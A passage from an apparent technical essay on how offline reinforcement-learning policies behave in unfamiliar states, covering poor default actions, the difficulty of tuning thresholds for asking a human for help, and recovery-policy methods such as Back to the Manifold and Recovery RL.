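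Kang and colleagues leave Q-learning and imitation to future work, so offline policies may not behave this way. If they do, the default will often be poor. A network that copies steering angles by minimising squared error would fall back on the average angle. If half the logged drivers passed a tree on the left and half on the right, the average is straight at the tree. For CQL with a strong penalty, the best constant Q-values rank actions by how often they appear in the log, so the default would be the most common action, whether or not it is cautious.

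Even a default that sounds cautious is safe only in some places. Suppose a car's network predicts the reward for braking hard and for driving on, and falls back on the log's averages in strange scenes:

| Situation | Brake hard | Drive on |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the log | −2 | −5 |
| Empty road, unknown object ahead | −1 | −20 |
| Busy motorway, odd reflection ahead, lorry close behind | −100 | −1 |

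The averages favour braking, so the car brakes in both strange scenes. This is right on the empty road but causes a collision on the motorway. More training on the same log wouldn't fix the problem, because the output no longer depends on the input and so must be the same on both roads.

Asking for help is a better default, but the car has to do something until help arrives. At 100 km/h it travels about 140 metres in the five seconds a person might need to take over.

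### What deference would require

To make an offline policy defer, a designer would have to add a signal that measures unfamiliarity while the agent runs, a threshold above which the agent stops following its policy, and a safe fallback. PessORL already computes one possible signal, the disagreement between its models, but uses it only in training. Other possible signals are the distance to the nearest logged state and an estimate of how densely the data cover a state.

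The threshold is hard to set because unfamiliar states are rare. Suppose one step in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and the signal detects 90% of these steps but also goes off on 1% of familiar ones. In 100,000 steps, it detects 90 unfamiliar steps and raises 999 false alarms, so only about 8% of the requests for help are necessary. A designer can measure the false alarms on held-out data, but not the misses, because the log has no unfamiliar states. The signal must also come early enough to prevent a mistake. In the CoinRun experiments with a mentor, methods that relied on the agent's internal state triggered requests for help only after the mistake.

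*Back to the Manifold* (2022) points out that offline reinforcement learning has no mechanism for recovering from unfamiliar conditions, such as a new starting position or a push. It adds a recovery policy to a policy that copies demonstrations. The recovery policy moves the robot in the direction in which the estimated density of the demonstrations rises fastest. The two policies together succeeded more often at handling objects than the copying policy did alone. However, the direct way back to familiar states isn't necessarily safe, because an obstacle absent from the demonstrations may be in the way.

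*Recovery RL* (2020) uses offline data to train a recovery policy and a network that estimates the risk of violating a constraint. Whenever the main policy proposes an action whose estimated risk is too high, the recovery policy acts instead. The main policy, however, learns online, and the network estimates risk rather than unfamiliarity. In a state unlike any in the data, the risk estimate is an extrapolation and may be too low.

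Neither method hands control to a person. Abstention by Kang and colleagues' classifier is closer to a request for help, but the classifier makes single decisions about images and doesn't have to control a car while waiting for a response.
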